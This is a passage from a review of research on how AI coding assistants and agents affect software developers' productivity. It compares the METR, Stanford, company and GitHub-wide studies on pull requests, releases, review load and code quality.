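| Stanford, complex brownfield | 0–9% less | 0–10% more | none published |

The Google and three-company results are almost identical. The Copilot experiment is much further from the rest than its usual description suggests. Measured as output, the three-company study's 26% gain is about a fifth of the Copilot experiment's 126%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, states that the three-company study "roughly halved" GitHub's figure, but this compares a saving in time with a gain in output.

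The conversion assumes that developers spend the saved time on more work of the same kind. Stanford measures output per month, so if a developer finishes early and goes to more meetings, the time saved will not appear in the score.

### Whether METR and Stanford conflict

METR's setting most resembles complex brownfield work, where Stanford reports a gain of 0–10% and some losses. METR's 16% loss and its whole interval lie below that range. But the range describes typical teams, and Stanford's distributions extend down to −20%, so a group of 16 developers could lose 16% without contradicting it. METR's codebases were complex, but its tasks were short, and Stanford's model might have rated many of them as simple. The relevant Stanford figure would then be 15–20%, and the gap would be much wider.

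The two groups also measured different things. METR timed individual tasks in open-source projects and randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Stanford scored the monthly output of company teams that had mostly chosen to adopt it. METR stopped timing once a change had passed review, whereas Stanford subtracted later rework. If AI caused more rework after review, METR's trial understated the slowdown.

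METR's data also suggest how AI could slow developers down and still raise their score under Stanford's model. On tasks with AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast time. If they also took 19% longer, then in each hour of actual work they wrote about 24% more lines but finished 16% fewer tasks. Stanford's expert-panel model uses the number of added lines as an input, so it might count some of this extra code as output. The 47% increase could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and the extra code may include useful tests or documentation. Scoring METR's 246 tasks with Stanford's model would show how much of the disagreement comes from measuring output differently.

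Differences between the developers might explain the rest. METR's participants knew their repositories extremely well, which leaves less for AI to add. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they considered themselves expert in, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. It is indirect, because the trial had no newcomers to the repositories for comparison. The second trial included newer and smaller projects, where Stanford's figures would predict larger gains, yet its newly recruited developers gained less than the returning ones. The intervals for the two groups overlap widely, though, and the missing tasks affect both estimates.

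Lack of practice with the tools is a less convincing explanation. Although 93% of the participants had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had used it slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. But Denisov-Blanch told Aviator that the learning period can last up to 100 hours, and only one developer in METR's trial had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. AI did speed that developer up, but one case isn't enough to tell whether practice was the reason.

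## Field studies of coding agents in 2026

Company records follow developers for much longer than METR's trial did, and by 2026 they also covered coding agents, which carry out a whole task instead of suggesting the next lines. The 2026 studies of these records found that commits and PRs increased by far more than 15–20%. But none of them measures effective output, so their figures can't simply replace the Stanford estimate.

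### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Denisov-Blanch co-wrote, studies the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers first used Cursor and then mostly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the company did not limit use of either tool.

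The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers used a staggered form of difference-in-differences, which relies on developers having started to use AI at different times. Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 PRs a month to 26, while colleagues whose use of AI hasn't changed go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect is 1.3/1.1, or about 18% more PRs. Anything that affects everyone equally in a given month, such as a holiday or pressure from management, cancels out.

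With separate controls for every calendar month, developers opened about 12% more PRs when they adopted AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The fitted equation is roughly

log gain = 0.11 + 0.025 × ln(1 + L),

where L is the number of AI-written lines a developer had accumulated by the previous month. The published figures imply that L was around 50,000 by April 2026, which gives a log gain of 0.38, or 1.46 times as many PRs. This is the researchers' main estimate.

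The predicted gain rises quickly at first. A developer with only 1,000 AI-written lines, perhaps a few days' work with an agent, is already predicted to gain about a third. The equation's logarithm produces this early rise, so the split between the initial 12% jump and later growth depends partly on the choice of formula. A month-by-month version shows 1.51 times as many PRs after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine, but it controls only for the mandate, not for each calendar month.

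Other methods give smaller effects. Two of them compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted AI, and estimate average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these figures are too low. In early 2026, PRs rose steeply among both users and apparent non-users, and both methods subtract that shared rise. This is correct if the rise came from pressure to meet the target, but it makes the estimates too low if the apparent non-users were using AI without it being recorded. Some of them were, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use had written at least one PR that the company labelled as made with AI.

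Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also don't seem to have split their work into smaller PRs, although a public target gives them a reason to. The median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. But longer PRs may just contain wordier code. With calendar-month controls, the effect of adoption on total lines changed was small and not statistically significant.

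The doubling was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per PR rose more than tenfold.

He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, since this one had generous budgets, many new repositories and a strong push to use AI. The tools weren't assigned at random, and the most productive developers may have used them most. The number of PRs is also only a proxy for productivity, and in the 350-person team Stanford studied, it rose without a matching rise in effective output. The study doesn't score this company's PRs with the expert-panel model, which would show whether the same thing happened here.

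A larger dataset from Microsoft points to a similar gain. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), who work for Microsoft, followed 16,223 of the company's engineers for 43 weeks. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks when they didn't use it, after adjusting for the time they spent coding. Comparing each engineer's own weeks controls for lasting differences in skill, but engineers may use Copilot most in weeks when their tasks are easy to finish.

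### Old and new repositories

Stanford's 2025 figures showed much smaller gains in existing codebases than in new projects, and the company study found a similar pattern. Adopting AI raised PRs by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was significant (p < 0.01).

The 12% gain in older repositories is close to what Stanford's table would predict for brownfield work, about 11% if half the tasks are simple. The match is partly luck, because the 12% has a p-value above 0.10. Its 95% interval therefore reaches at least from −2% to +29%, so the older repositories could have gained nothing or quite a lot. The 12% also comes from the version of the analysis without calendar-month controls. Adding those controls cut the gain across all repositories from 42% to 22%, and would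 probably shrink the 12% as well.

The old and new repositories differed in more than age. The company's old core is written in Ruby and dates from 2012, while its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. Some repositories counted as "new" were four years old by the end of the study, so they were not really greenfield projects. Developers may also have moved some of their time from old repositories to new ones, which would exaggerate the gain in the new code and understate it in the old.

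There is less evidence on complexity, because none of the 2026 studies sorts tasks by difficulty. He et al. sorted PRs by purpose and estimated that, at April 2026 usage, developers opened 2.1 times as many PRs for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. Both categories can include easy and hard tasks, so these estimates don't show whether agents have closed the gap between simple and complex work.

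The gain was 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the next level up, but these differences were not significant. Managers gained 86%, probably because many had written little code before. In the earlier Copilot trial at Microsoft, by contrast, junior developers seemed to gain most.

### The review bottleneck

Other developers had to review the extra PRs. The company's total number of PRs rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to AI reviewers. The share of PRs with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Only 21% received a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39%.

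Pull requests labelled as made with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The most likely explanation is that they waited for busy reviewers, although they may also have been harder to understand in ways that size doesn't capture.

The share of PRs that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled PR with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers adjusted for their generally higher activity. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because reversals don't capture problems that nobody notices for months, and people were examining less of the code. The researchers also had no records of outages or customer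 complaints.

Stanford's measure would miss much of this cost, because it gives no separate credit for reviewing.

### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study of the gap between writing code and delivering software. It examined the public work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. It compared autocomplete, interactive agents that edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take a task and submit a PR.

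The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. Current non-users would have been a poor comparison because many might be using AI privately. But this method counts anything else that changed during the year as an effect of AI. As a check, the researchers applied it to Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. The method may therefore overstate gains somewhat, but not by enough to explain the results for agents.

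Autocomplete raised commits by about 36%, interactive agents by 109% and autonomous agents by 34%. The researchers add these up to get cumulative gains of roughly 40%, 140% and 180%. The autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the researchers didn't observe the 180% gain in any one group.

The headline figure also isn't typical of full-time professionals. The study averages percentage changes, so when an occasional programmer goes from one commit a week to three, that counts as a 200% gain. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who made about 20 a week. For the most active quarter, all three effects add up to about 90%, half the headline figure.

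The gains were much smaller at the later stages of producing software:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Model's prediction for autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | starting value | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 34% |
| PRs | 11% | 19% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% | 14% |
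| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | not estimated |

A release is a numbered version that people can install or use. The first two tools together raised releases by about 30%. Autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves and have no separate estimate, so the 30% is most fairly compared with the 140% rise in commits.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as checking code or deciding what to include. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. Above one, enough of either can largely replace the other. The researchers estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

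If output at one stage grows by a factor G, the model predicts that output at the next stage grows by

[0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The 0.75 is the weight on the previous stage's output. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives 1.54 times as many files. Repeating the calculation gives the other predictions in the table. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%, because the human effort stays the same.

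Interactive agents raised it by 187%, far above this ceiling, so they must also help with work beyond writing lines of code, as the researchers also conclude. The researchers estimated their elasticity from autocomplete alone, fitting two parameters to five numbers, and they describe the model as highly stylised. The model plausibly explains why gains shrink, but its elasticity of 0.25 does not measure the bottleneck that agents face.

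Counting releases may also understate what developers deliver. A project that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule even if each version has twice as many features. The Stanford group rejects release frequency as a productivity measure for much the same reason.

Before coding agents became common, 30,000–50,000 new apps appeared in Apple's store each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users have no time to find them. These are consumer apps, so the figures are weak evidence about software that companies write for their own use.

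The study also suggests that gains grow over time more because models improve than because developers get more practice. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such growth. He and colleagues could not separate the effects of better models and practice at their company, because the estimated effect of a made-up release date in August 2025 was as large as those of the real ones.

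### Code quality and instructions for agents

Agents seem to add less where developers already use AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent with similar projects that had none. Monthly commits rose by 36% where the agent was the first visible AI tool, but by only 3% where developers had already used an AI code editor. The 3% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −14% to +23%, and those projects were also larger and more popular. Still, a company that moves from Copilot to agents will probably gain less than one that starts with no AI.

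Code quality got worse in both groups. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 39% on average, and warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18%.

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalysed these projects in August 2026 to see whether written instructions for agents made a difference. Such a file might tell every agent to run the code checks before it declares a task finished. (The 441 company repositories in that paper served to develop the classification, and the results on speed and quality come from the open-source projects.) Where agents were the first AI tool, the changes were:

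| | No instructions or settings | With instructions or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from code checks | +24% | +14% |

The authors call the result hypothesis-generating. Only 3.8% of the projects with such files had added one before the month they adopted agents. Teams that write instructions may also review more carefully or use better models. If the two complexity estimates are independent, they differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the gap could easily be chance. The study doesn't show that the files halve the damage, but a few pages of instructions take little time to write, so teams may reasonably try them anyway.

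Obstbaum went further in a June 2026 talk, *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (Obstbaum and Willoughby, 2026), saying that rework no longer rises in teams that have set up their agents well. This would matter a great deal for the Stanford estimate, because rework cancelled about half of the gross gain in 2025.

Obstbaum gave no figures for rework, and also said that complexity and duplicated code now fall in these teams. In the published analysis, however, complexity rose by 27% and duplication by 14% in open-source projects with instructions. The talk may have drawn on company data with different results, since Obstbaum also mentioned pull requests and reversals, which the published analysis doesn't cover. Even if he is right, most teams would not benefit yet, because two-thirds of the 441 company repositories had no instructions or settings that counted.

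### The loss of the control group

The Stanford group's 2025 estimate, a median productivity gain of 10%, relied on comparing engineers who used AI with engineers who didn't. By the time of the talk, the group had enrolled about 150,000 engineers, but Obstbaum said that practically everyone had started using AI. The group had therefore lost its comparison group and had to change its method. METR had the same problem when developers refused to work without AI.

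More data can't fix this, because comparing heavy and light users doesn't show what either group would have achieved without AI. Teams can still be compared with themselves before they adopted it, but models improve and managers and projects change in the meantime. Using developers from a year earlier as the comparison, as Demirer and colleagues did, has the same weakness, which gets worse as the last year without widespread AI gets further away.

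The group can still compare teams with one another. Obstbaum reported a gap in output of up to 60%, with no meaningful change among the teams at the bottom. The 2025 gap of 19 percentage points was between the upper and lower quartiles, and "up to 60%" may be the gap between the very top and very bottom teams, so the two figures don't show how fast the gap has grown.

The stability of engineers' rankings also fell, from about 0.70 before AI to 0.45 afterwards, where 1 would mean that nobody changed places. Many people moved from the bottom group to the top. Obstbaum suspects that some of them used to spend their time reviewing code and helping colleagues, and now have time to write more code themselves. If so, part of the measured gain comes from people moving from work that the Stanford model doesn't count to work that it does.
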